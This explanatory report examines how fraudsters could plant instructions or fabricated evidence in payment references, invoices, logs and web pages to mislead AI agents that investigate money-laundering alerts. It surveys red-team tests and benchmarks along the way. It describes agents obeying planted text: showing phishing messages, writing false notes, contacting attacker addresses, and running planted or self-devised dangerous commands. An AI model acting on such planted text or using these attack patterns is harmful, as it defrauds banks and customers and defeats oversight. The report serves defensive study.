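# How fraudsters can poison the evidence that AI investigators read, and which defences last

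## How AI agents investigate fraud and money-laundering alerts

Anti-money laundering (AML) is the set of checks that financial firms must run to find and report criminal money. Most of the daily work starts when a monitoring system raises an alert about a customer or transaction, which someone must then investigate. Most alerts turn out to have an innocent explanation, but finding it is slow. FIS (2026), a large supplier of banking software, put US financial institutions' AML spending at $35–40 billion a year and said that investigators spend most of their time collecting evidence from disconnected systems before they can analyse it. The return looks poor, since McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites an Interpol figure that the industry detects only about 2 percent of criminal flows.

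Banks and payment firms have begun to use AI agents to investigate fraud and money-laundering alerts. A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write fitting responses to the text it receives. An agent is a language model that can repeatedly use tools, such as a database query or a web search, while it works on a task. An investigative agent gathers evidence on an alert, weighs it and recommends closing or escalating the case. No model can take in everything that a bank and the web hold on a customer, so the agent depends on retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and gives some of them to the model.

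Much of what the agent retrieves comes from the people under investigation. They write payment references, supply invoices, file company records and may own the web pages about themselves. This gives them a way to influence the agent's conclusion without breaking into any of the bank's systems.

### One alert, from flag to report

Suppose a small furniture importer receives forty payments from private individuals in three weeks and sends nearly all the money to a single company abroad. The bank's monitoring system, usually a mix of fixed rules and statistical scoring, compares these payments with the importer's past behaviour and raises an alert.

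The agent starts with the bank's own records: the account history, the reference text on each payment, the identity documents the owner supplied when opening the account, and any earlier cases. It then checks the foreign company in a public register, reads any invoices the importer has supplied to explain the transfers, and searches for adverse media, meaning public reports that link a person or company to crime or misconduct. It also compares the activity with typologies, the catalogued patterns of known laundering schemes, such as collecting many small sums and quickly passing them on.

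The agent finishes by writing a summary and recommending whether to close the alert or escalate it. Closing it ends the investigation, but the file stays in the bank's records, where a later investigation may retrieve it. Escalating it leads to a fuller investigation, and if that finds grounds for suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities, which in the United States means the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). American banks generally have 30 days from detection to file, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. Most of the serious attacks aim to get an alert closed, because a wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again, while a wrongly escalated one takes extra time but gets a second look.

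### An adverse-media agent, stage by stage

Banks rarely publish how their agents work, but a detailed public design exists for one part of the job, adverse media screening. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an open-source agent built at the University of Luxembourg.

The agent builds a Google query from a name, plus a date of birth or known affiliations if the bank has them. It keeps the top results (ten in the published tests) and can filter out social media profiles, generic directories and file types it cannot handle. A crawler then downloads each page and removes menus and advertisements. The agent logs pages that fail to load or parse and excludes them from the assessment.

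The software then splits the text into chunks of 500 or 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which overlap by 10 percent so that nothing is lost at the boundaries. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. To answer a question, the agent can fetch the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's, so the language model reads only those parts of a long page.

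The agent gives every page three scores between 0 and 1: how confident the model is that the page describes a person of this name, how negative the description is, and how risky the activity attributed to the person is. The model must base the negativity and risk scores only on explicit statements in the text. This rule limits speculation by the model, but it doesn't protect against pages whose explicit statements are false.

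Each answer comes with a short justification. The agent averages the scores for each question across all pages, so harmless pages dilute the effect of damaging ones. Finally, it gives the model the questions, the page-by-page scores and the justifications, and asks how risky it would be to do business with the person. The model replies with the Adverse Media Index, also between 0 and 1. Instead of using a fixed formula, the model weighs how consistent the evidence is across pages, how serious the matter is, and how likely the pages are to concern the right person.

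Chernakov and colleagues ran the agent with three models from 2025 on four groups. Prolific computer scientists served as the clean group. The others were politically exposed persons (holders of prominent public office, whom AML rules treat as a higher corruption risk), people on regulators' watchlists, and people under US sanctions. The mean scores were:

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
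|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politically exposed | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Watchlisted | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The sanctioned people and the academics scored far apart, and all three models put the groups in the same order. Watchlists record fines, bans and investor warnings, yet the people on them averaged about 0.17, far nearer to the academics than to the sanctioned. This average isn't a miss rate, because it doesn't show the spread of scores and some watchlist entries concern minor matters. Still, a launderer with an account to protect probably resembles a watchlisted person more than a sanctioned one, whom an ordinary name check against the sanctions list would already catch. The academics were also an easy clean group, since well-known researchers have plenty of harmless pages about them.

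Nobody in these tests was trying to fool the agent, but Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on the search engine. The agent misses any report that Google has not indexed or ranks too low, and search engine optimisation affects the ranking. They present the agent as an aid to human reviewers, who can read its justifications, rather than a replacement for them.

### Who uses such agents at the end of 2026

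The most prominent commercial product comes from FIS and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In its May 2026 announcement, FIS said the agent would assemble evidence from a bank's core systems as soon as a case opens, compare the activity with known typologies and bring the highest-risk cases to investigators. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were the first to work with it. FIS promised general availability in the second half of the year, and on October 16 it announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the product was commercially available as AML Investigations Agent. According to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026), any US bank can buy it, even if it is not an FIS client.

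Other suppliers were already selling investigation agents. Oracle added them to its case-management service in March 2025 and offered them worldwide to institutions of all sizes. First National Bank of Omaha, which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses agents from Nasdaq Verafin. Its chief risk officer says in Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* that adopting them "wasn't a major leap". The bank says the agents halve research time on fraud, sanctions and laundering alerts, according to Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026). In October Sigma360 (2026) launched an agent for enhanced due diligence, the deeper background check on riskier customers, and advertised an 87 percent cut in investigation time. Both time savings are the companies' own figures, and neither measures how often the agents are right.

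How much the agents may decide alone varies considerably. FIS and Anthropic say that the investigator makes every decision and that every conclusion links back to its source data. Oracle describes its agents' narratives as a supplement to the investigator's own analysis. Verafin goes further. In *Agentic AI Streamlining the Future of ACH Fraud Detection*, Williamson (2026) promotes agents as a way to sharply reduce the number of alerts that need human review. McKinsey's consultants would go further still, with agents that run investigations from alert to case closure. In the model they describe, people step in on typically less than 15 to 20 percent of cases, each person supervises twenty or more agents, and a sample of the output is checked for quality.

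An agent that only advises can still influence decisions. By ranking cases for a busy investigator, it strongly influences which ones get proper attention, even if a human makes the final decision to close them. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person looks beyond the evidence the agent selected.

American regulators have so far given banks little specific guidance on how to test AI agents. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives new guidance on managing model risk but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems. BRG's *AI in Financial Institutions Report 2026* (2026) points to a proposed FinCEN rule that would give banks a reason to adopt agents quickly. Under the rule, authorities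 considering enforcement against a bank could take into account its use of AI tools to produce useful information for law enforcement.

### Measured performance and its gaps

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, July 2026) is the fullest audit of the public evidence. It reviews 49 sources on language models in fraud work, content moderation and related security research, 18 of which concern fraud and investigation. Most of those 18 reported accuracy on stored data, and three included evidence from human users or investigation-level review. None reported how long a single decision takes, what it costs in dollars, or whether the model's confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 percent of the cases it gives a 90 percent chance of fraud turn out to be fraud.

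Only three of the systems were agents that carry out an investigation in several steps. Co-Investigator AI drafts AML narratives, CASE collects intelligence on scams, and the FAA Framework investigates credit-card fraud. FAA was evaluated the most thoroughly, on 500 investigations averaging about seven steps each, with scores for the evidence it recovered and the logical consistency of its reasoning. The evaluation did not include an adversary. Most of the fraud sources included no adversarial tests, and Gabani found no published test that combined several kinds of attack on a whole fraud-review process under a realistic threat model.

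Gabani worked alone, searched more deliberately for moderation evidence than for fraud evidence, and stopped coding in May 2026, before FIS's release. Firms may also hold private results that they cannot publish without helping criminals. But a bank would need to know how well calibrated an agent is and how well it resists attack before letting it close alerts. FIS's own list of evaluation measures includes cost per case, manual work and review time, but neither calibration nor resistance to attack.

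### Who can write to the evidence

An attacker must get text or records in front of the agent, and some ways of doing this cost far more than others. The costs below are rough judgements based on how each kind of record is created.

| Evidence | Who can write to it | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | Anyone who sends the customer money, including the customer from another account | The price of one small payment; the field is short |
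| Identity document | The issuing state; a forger; a customer who uses someone else's document | Moderate: the document must pass the bank's checks |
| Invoice | The customer or a cooperating trading partner, who controls every word | Almost nothing, but more if it must match shipping records or a real counterparty |
| Company register | Directors and their agents, through filings | A filing fee and the legal risk of a false statement; more where the registry verifies filings |
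| News | Journalists and editors; indirectly, anyone who issues a press release or sets up a site that looks like a newspaper | Low for a press release or imitation site, high for an established newspaper |
| Web page | Anyone, on a site of their own | A few dollars a year for the site; considerably more to rank high in a search |
| Stored case | Bank staff and the agent; the customer only through text that an earlier investigation copied into the file | No direct access without an insider; otherwise the effort of getting through an earlier investigation |

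Professional launderers were already using false invoices and shell companies long before language models existed, so adding a few sentences aimed at the agent takes them little extra work. The bank's own ledger is harder to tamper with. A customer can't alter the amount or date of a past payment, but does choose which payments to make. Gabani also points out that legitimate case records can contain text that an attacker controls, so the bank's records aren't fully separate from outside material.

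### What attackers want and what they know

The attacker's obvious aim is to get the agent to recommend closing the case, or at least to rank it so low that no investigator reaches it in time. For the importer above, a plausible contract and a few reassuring pages about the foreign buyer might be enough.

Some attackers want to get someone else into trouble. False reports that tie a business rival to fraud could lead a bank to restrict or close the rival's accounts. A launderer might also direct suspicion at a partner in the same chain of payments. These attackers don't need an account at the bank because they only have to publish false information where the AI agent will find it.

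Attackers can also use the cruder method of overloading the human investigators. If a bank follows McKinsey's advice and has enough staff to handle 20 percent of cases, an attacker who raises the escalated share to 40 percent doubles their work, even if they dismiss every false alarm. The real case then waits in the queue or gets a hurried review.

Fraudsters' last aim is to find out about the investigation so they can move the money before the bank acts. Bank staff must not tell the customer about it, but an AI agent that opens web pages can reveal it by accident. The suspect may own a site the agent visits and see the visit in the site's log.

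What an attacker can achieve also depends on how much they know. The least informed attacker knows only that banks use language models, and writes text meant to work on any of them. A better-informed attacker knows the product, the model behind it and the kinds of evidence it reads, and can rehearse against a copy. An insider may know the exact instructions and the score at which a case escalates. Feedback helps attackers whatever they know at the start, because even an outsider can see whether a payment goes through or an account freezes, and can try again. An adaptive attacker is one who knows or learns the defence and changes the attack to get around it.

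Fraudsters can rehearse attacks more easily when many banks buy from few suppliers. Among the companies that supply core software to banks, Fiserv has chosen OpenAI, FIS has chosen Anthropic and Jack Henry has chosen Google, as Pape reported in *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions* (2026). Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude for one purpose or another, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026). Anyone can pay for access to the same family of models, build a rough imitation of an investigative agent around it, and try a thousand versions of an invoice without setting off an alert at any bank. Fraudsters can test attacks directly on Chernakov and colleagues' agent, because its code is public. An attack may work even if the fraudster guesses the wrong model. Gabani cites a large public competition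 in which prompt injections, text that a model reads as evidence but follows as instructions, transferred between providers' models.

The copy will be imperfect because a bank's instructions, thresholds and customer data are private, and the supplier can change the model without notice. An attacker can improve the copy by opening accounts at a small bank that uses the same product and watching what happens to them. This is slow and risks exposure, but a method that works there may work at every other bank with the product.

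Gabani's review includes no case of a launderer who manipulated an anti-money-laundering AI agent. The incidents it lists concern workplace assistants such as Slack's and ServiceNow's, other business software, and a hacker who used a language model in an intrusion. The lack of a case is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because the review did not set out to find such cases, banks seldom publicise their failures, and a successful manipulation leaves a closed alert that looks like thousands of others.

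## Instructions planted in payments, documents and web pages

An attacker can plant a prompt injection, text that the model follows as an instruction, in anything the agent fetches during normal work. In the furniture importer's case, it could be in the reference line of one of the forty payments, a note at the bottom of an invoice, or a web page about the foreign buyer.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

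A language model receives one long sequence of tokens. The bank's instructions usually come first, then the details of the alert, then whatever the agent's searches return. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give instructions from the operator, here the bank, more weight than retrieved text. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model learned the weighting from examples, so neither guarantees that a sentence in an invoice will influence the model less than a sentence from the bank.

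Databases had a similar weakness, and programmers found a reliable fix. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a customer types as their name, a customer can change what the command does by typing command language instead of a name. The fix is a parametrised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and the database works out the command's structure before filling the slot. The database then treats whatever the customer typed as a value, even if it looks like a command.

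A language model has no such step. It works out what to do from the whole text at once, and it has to understand the invoice to do its job. A developer can put the invoice between labels and tell the model to obey nothing inside them, but the model has to interpret that instruction along with everything else. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) draws the same comparison with databases and concludes that guardrails can only make a model less likely to obey planted instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives outside content the authority that belongs to the people it works for.

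Discarding every sentence that looks like an instruction wouldn't work either, because genuine evidence contains many instructions. Suppliers demand payment by a certain date in their invoices, and one launderer may tell another to split a transfer. The agent has to report these instructions without following them.

### The two-cent transfer to bunq

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (April 2026) describe a test in which their security firm, Blue41, attacked the assistant. Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts and is not an investigative agent.

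The tester sent a customer €0.02 with instructions for the model in the payment's description field. The attack took effect only when the customer asked the assistant in the bank's app an ordinary question, such as what their recent transactions were. The assistant then fetched the transactions, including the two-cent payment, and passed them to the model. The model followed the instructions and showed the customer a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again. Such a message is very believable because it appears inside the bank's app and can mention real transactions.

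Bunq already had guardrails, which are filters that check the text going into or coming out of a model. In Blue41's examples, a filter caught a crude injection with high confidence. The injection that succeeded had no stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions and resembled an ordinary transaction description. It became harmful only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and other data, so a filter that checked the description alone had little evidence of an attack.

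Blue41 and bunq discussed keeping descriptions away from the model unless a question requires them, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting the links that the assistant shows, and monitoring its output for anomalies. The two firms then confirmed that the measures bunq had put in place fixed the problem.

Some of these changes would help an investigative agent less. It can't skip payment references, because they are often the evidence it needs. Restricting links doesn't stop an attacker who only wants the alert closed. The harmful output would then be an ordinary paragraph saying that forty private individuals had paid deposits on sofas.

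The test closest to AML work is a case in *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial agents. An attacker sends an agent that reviews cross-border transfers a message disguised as a system test requested by the IT department. The agent then splits 1,000,000 into ten transfers of 100,000, which evades the reporting of large amounts. The case shows that forged authority can fool an agent in an AML setting, but because the attacker typed the message directly to the agent, it doesn't show whether text in a payment record could do the same.

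### Notes left for a forensic assistant

Police and company examiners have begun to use language models to search seized computers and phones. Like banks, they have to read the evidence closely even though the suspect wrote much of it. Breitinger and colleagues describe how a suspect can interfere with evidence before a model reads it. The suspect can destroy it, hide it, make it too large or too damaged to process, falsify it, or put an instruction in it, which is the only one of these methods that is new with language models.

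Fraudsters can plant falsehoods for the reader to believe, such as a changed GPS coordinate in a photo, or instructions for the reader to obey. The same sentence can be either, depending on who reads it. If a note says that someone has already verified a file as irrelevant, a human examiner will treat that as a claim to check, while a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. A defender can't tell from the text alone which will happen. The difference between falsehoods and instructions affects the choice of defence, because a filter that looks for instructions will miss a plain lie.

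Breitinger and colleagues also describe a "perception gap" between conventional forensic software, the human examiner and the model. The examiner cannot see white text on a white page, but the software extracts it and passes it to the model. Conversely, the examiner can read text inside a picture, but a model that handles only text never receives it. Similarly, a bank's investigator who opens an invoice and an agent that reads its extracted text may see different content. The investigator can then approve the agent's summary in good faith without seeing the hidden sentence that influenced it.

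The researchers demonstrated three attacks on an assistant that ran a small open model, gemma-4-12b, and read a disk image through Autopsy, a widely used forensic program. Each attack was a note in plain, visible text.

In the first, the disk held two photos of rhinoceroses and a note made to look like the output of an automated picture classifier. The note labelled the animals as triceratopses and included an instruction to drop the rhinoceros label. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. It couldn't check the photos because its connection to Autopsy returned every file as text. When the researchers gave it a way to view images, the same model reported that the note contradicted the photos. This fix worked for one of the two models they tried.

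The second note told the assistant to record in the examiner's working folder that the disk image was corrupt and its contents unreliable. The suspect couldn't know where the folder was, so the note told the assistant to find it, and the assistant searched the available directories until it found a place to write the file. The attack required permission to write files, which the examiner had granted.

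The third note claimed that the case was part of a quality-assurance programme and that the assistant had to contact a web address before reporting any result. Contacting the address would tell the suspect that the investigation had started. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the note might be an attack, but the model still contacted the address.

These results are proofs of concept, each from a single run on a small model. In wider testing, some attacks also worked on other small open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but they worked less often on larger models. Many attempts failed because the assistant never opened the note. Breitinger and colleagues think the attacks work within a narrow range of capability, where a model can find the note but can't recognise the trick. They have not yet tested the large commercial models that banks use.

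Exposure, the share of runs in which the attacker's content reaches the model, would be higher at a bank because of how the agent collects its evidence. A forensic assistant may have to pick one file out of hundreds of thousands, whereas an agent investigating forty suspicious payments will normally read the references on all forty. The first demonstration is the most relevant to banks because it needed no special permission. Limits on what an agent may do can stop it from writing a file or contacting a website, but not from reaching a false conclusion.

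### Poisoned logs

Security teams use language models to sort through logs, the automatic records of what happens on a computer system. An intruder writes part of these records, because a server logs the web addresses people request and the usernames they try. An intruder can therefore plant instructions for the model while breaking in, just as a fraudster can plant them in the reference line of a suspicious payment.

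Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested planted instructions on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using synthetic logs. They planted text in 120 malicious entries per test and asked the model to classify each event, summarise it or recommend a response. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify a malicious event as benign. Text written to look like a note from a security administrator succeeded 68 percent of the time.

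Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a reassuring verdict, succeeded in 96 percent of cases. The corrupted summaries usually left out the attack, softened it or concluded that no action was needed. Almost none labelled the event benign, so a monitor that checked only for false labels would have missed nearly all of them. Part of the gap between 68 and 96 percent arises because these omissions and softened accounts counted as successes. The result is still a concern for banks, because an investigative agent's main product is a written summary. Simple defences cut the attacks' average success rate across all tests from 26.6 to 11.8 percent.

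*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) used more capable models and gave them tools to run commands. It planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud records and ran each five times on eight models. The agent's instructions were either to investigate and fix problems or only to investigate and report.

| Model | Ran the planted command when asked to fix problems | Ran it when told only to report | Noticed the injection when asked to fix problems |
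|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

The drop in the report-only column is less reassuring for banks than it looks, because Shah counted only the commands that agents ran. An agent that ran no commands but repeated the planted explanation in its report would have counted as safe. If an agent only writes recommendations, a fraudster only needs it to repeat that explanation.

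Noticing an injection also didn't reliably protect a model from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19 percent of trials it ran a different dangerous command it had devised itself, which it never did on harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, so its rate is weak evidence about the injections' effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a suspicious command, removed the most obviously malicious part and ran the rest.

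An attack's success depended heavily on its wording. GPT-4o ignored one with an obvious marker in all five trials but followed one that cited an invented company procedure in all five. Commercial filters had the same problem as bunq's. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format.

A more recent paper, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), tests injections in synthetic business documents, which are closer to invoices and company records. Models used the documents to produce compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent against GPT-4o and more than 83 percent against three small open models. Blunt overrides succeeded 0 percent of the time against Sonnet 5 and attempts to extract data 2 percent, but other kinds of injection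 worked much better.

### Planted instructions on the open web

Fraudsters have already used hidden text to try to influence an AI reviewer. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The fraudsters hid text in the page telling an AI ad checker that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and repeated the word "approved" several times. This is the closest known parallel to a money launderer planting text for a bank's AI agent, because the fraudsters were trying to influence the system that would judge them. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in use.

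Most injections on the web have other purposes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They checked the matches by hand and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the crawl alone, about eight pages in a million contained an injection.

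Site owners placed 78 percent of the injections, mainly to confuse or repel the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Human visitors couldn't see 87 percent of the injections. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 percent of them, and the most common template tells the model to return random numbers. About 1,500 injections tried to improve someone's reputation, for instance by demanding a positive review or telling the model to trust no other source. A launderer who wanted clean adverse-media results would write something similar.

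To measure the effect, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. Across all models, the share of runs in which the model obeyed was:

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% |
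| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% |
| Full server response | 0.2% |

Small models reading plain text obeyed the hidden instruction most often, in 8 percent of runs, while commercial models obeyed in only 5 of 800 runs. Plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that someone hid the instruction from human readers. The adverse-media agent that Chernakov and colleagues built also strips pages down before the model reads them. The rate for the full response was very low partly because a quarter of those runs produced errors, mostly on pages that were too long for the model.

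Khodayari and colleagues searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases, so their count of pages is a minimum. The search would have missed a text like the one in the bunq test, which avoided the usual wording. It would also have missed a site that shows one page to ordinary crawlers and another to a bank's agent.

### What attackers achieve when they aim at one agent

The web templates were mostly blunt, fixed texts for any model that happened to read them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers attackers who could target a particular agent and try again. In a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of this. Participants succeeded 8,648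 times, including at least once against every model.

Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5 percent of attempts. The rate was 4.8 percent for Kimi K2, 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 percent. The other eight models fell between the highest and lowest rates, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 among the more resistant. Attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts against agents that used tools such as email or shopping systems, a higher rate than for the other types of agent. These tool-using agents resemble an investigative agent more than the coding agents do.

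These rates look no worse than those from the web survey, but they count every failed draft, and a fraudster needs only one draft to work. When the results are counted by scenario instead, participants in the competition beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Attackers can also reuse attacks that work. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 percent against Qwen3 VL, the most susceptible. The few that had already succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. One participant's template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A fraudster who finds a template like that could sell it to others.

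Targeting also changes what attackers ask the model to do. A request for random numbers is suspicious because it has nothing to do with summarising a page. Competitors saw the agent's whole conversation before writing their instructions, and the harmful action was always closely related to the agent's current task, such as marking an important email as read while sorting the inbox. Closing an alert fits an investigative agent's task just as well, because the agent closes most alerts anyway.

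In other respects, the competition was easier for attackers than a bank would be. Attackers knew which action to aim for, could see the agent's replies and faced no external filters, because the organisers had asked for them to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A fraudster normally can't see any of the agent's work, but practising on a copy of the agent would restore part of this advantage.

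Repeated attempts made attacks more likely to succeed in a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a very strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured rate of 63 percent suggests that some targets resist the attack however often it is repeated, while others fail after a few attempts.

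Repeated attempts against a real bank carry a risk that the competitors didn't face, because each failed injection stays in the payment record or the case file. An instruction addressed to the bank's AI is a strong sign of guilt if anyone notices it. A careful fraudster would test injections on a copy of the AI first and send the bank only one that works.

The 13 models are now a generation or more old, and the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models still have the weakness. By OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. Attacks through material the agent reads succeeded 3.77 percent of the time, roughly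 75 times as often.

Attackers are improving too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes AI models that write injections, observe the results and revise them. More capable models do this better, and Gemini 4 Argon was particularly good at rewording an injection so that the target model did not treat it as suspicious. A fraudster with a copy of a bank's agent could leave such a model to write and test thousands of drafts on it, a job that took hundreds of people in the competition.

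## False articles and claims that contain no instructions

A fraudster can also use fabricated evidence, which is false content that contains no instruction and works only if the reader believes it. Examples include an invoice for sofas that nobody made and a trade-press article about a warehouse that doesn't exist. An agent that accepts such evidence is still weighing it as the bank asked, but reaches the wrong conclusion because the evidence is false.

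### Why injection detectors miss lies

A false invoice can match a true one in layout, wording and tone, and it contains no instructions for an injection detector to find. Rereading it will not reveal that the sale never took place. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) makes the same point about a report of a chief executive's arrest. A fake report can look like a genuine one, and an investigator can tell them apart only by checking the source or independent market data.

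Wang and Saxena put planted instructions and fabricated news into the news feed of a simple stock-trading agent. The instructions changed 14 percent of its decisions on average, while the fabricated news changed 62 percent. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, but plain false facts still succeeded 93 percent of the time against the larger GPT-4o. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, which gave 13 models doctored search results and asked for recommendations of products and services. Instructions hidden in a page succeeded 0.3 percent of the time, while a page from an invented institution succeeded 14 percent of the time.

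Some filters look for odd language. They suit older attacks, in which a program tuned strings of words to rank well in a search, often producing gibberish. Lies written by a language model read smoothly. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that snippets with planted text were slightly more fluent than untouched ones, so a filter for odd language would throw out real users' posts first. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tested a defence with a reported detection rate of 94 percent and found that it caught only 27 to 38 percent of fluent false passages. That test was on the training material of a small fact-checking model, not an agent's search results.

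### One invented news article

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) measures how a single invented article can affect a forecasting system, a language model that searches the news and predicts, for example, whether a share price will rise or a team will win. Like investigative agents, these systems search for evidence, read it and commit to a conclusion, although they don't investigate anyone.

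The attacker in this study knows the question and can publish, but can't see the model, its searches or its answers. They write one article in the style of a news agency, about an invented event that favours the answer they want, and publish it where the system may find it. The article gives the model no instructions and makes no forecast of its own.

Zhang and Stadie ran the attack in two ways. In Protocol A, they put the article at the top of the five passages that the model read, to test how far the model follows it. In Protocol B, they added the article to an archive of a few thousand genuine news passages and let the system search as usual, to test how often the article reaches the model.

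The main measure is the reversal rate, the share of forecasts opposed to the attacker that moved to the attacker's side. Zhang and Stadie used 183 questions about stocks and 308 real questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The rows for fabricated and genuine articles come from Protocol A:

| What the model read | Measure | Stock questions | Prediction-market questions |
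|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated article | Reversal rate | 82% | 74% |
| No fabricated article | Reversal rate | 17% | 5% |
| Fabricated article | Decisions changed | 64% | 52% |
| Genuine article | Decisions changed | 22% | 17% |

Forecasts vary from run to run, so some reverse without any attack, as the second row shows. All five models usually followed the article. On the stock questions, the reversal rate ranged from 75 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97 percent for Grok 4.20. In the prediction markets, it was highest for politics, at 88 percent, and lowest for sports, at 51 percent. Zhang and Stadie also cite a parallel study by Lu and Zhang, in which one article reversed about half the forecasts of small open models.

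The genuine articles served as a control, because any new document might change a forecast. They changed decisions about a third as often as the fabricated ones, so most of the effect came from what the fabricated article claimed. This doesn't show that models believe lies more readily than truths, because the attacker wrote the fabrication to bear on the question, whereas the genuine article was another story from the same weeks. A true report of an equally dramatic event might have changed the forecast as much, and that change would have been justified.

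The harm didn't show in average accuracy. On the stock questions, accuracy was 48 percent without the attack and 52 percent with it, a difference small enough to be chance. But it fell from 50 to 15 percent when the attacker had backed the wrong direction, and rose from 46 to 86 percent when the attacker happened to be right. A launderer who wants an alert closed always pushes the agent towards the wrong answer. Because such cases are a small part of a bank's alerts, the agent could clear them and still look accurate overall.

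Contradictory evidence didn't make the models cautious either. When Zhang and Stadie supplied two fabricated articles that supported opposite directions, 31 percent of the forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68 percent without fabricated articles. Of the 614 written explanations, 83 percent mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction.

### Why a model can't recognise invented news

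A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, and that text can't show whether a later event was real or invented. The model can still assess whether a story is plausible and well written, but a competent liar's story will be both.

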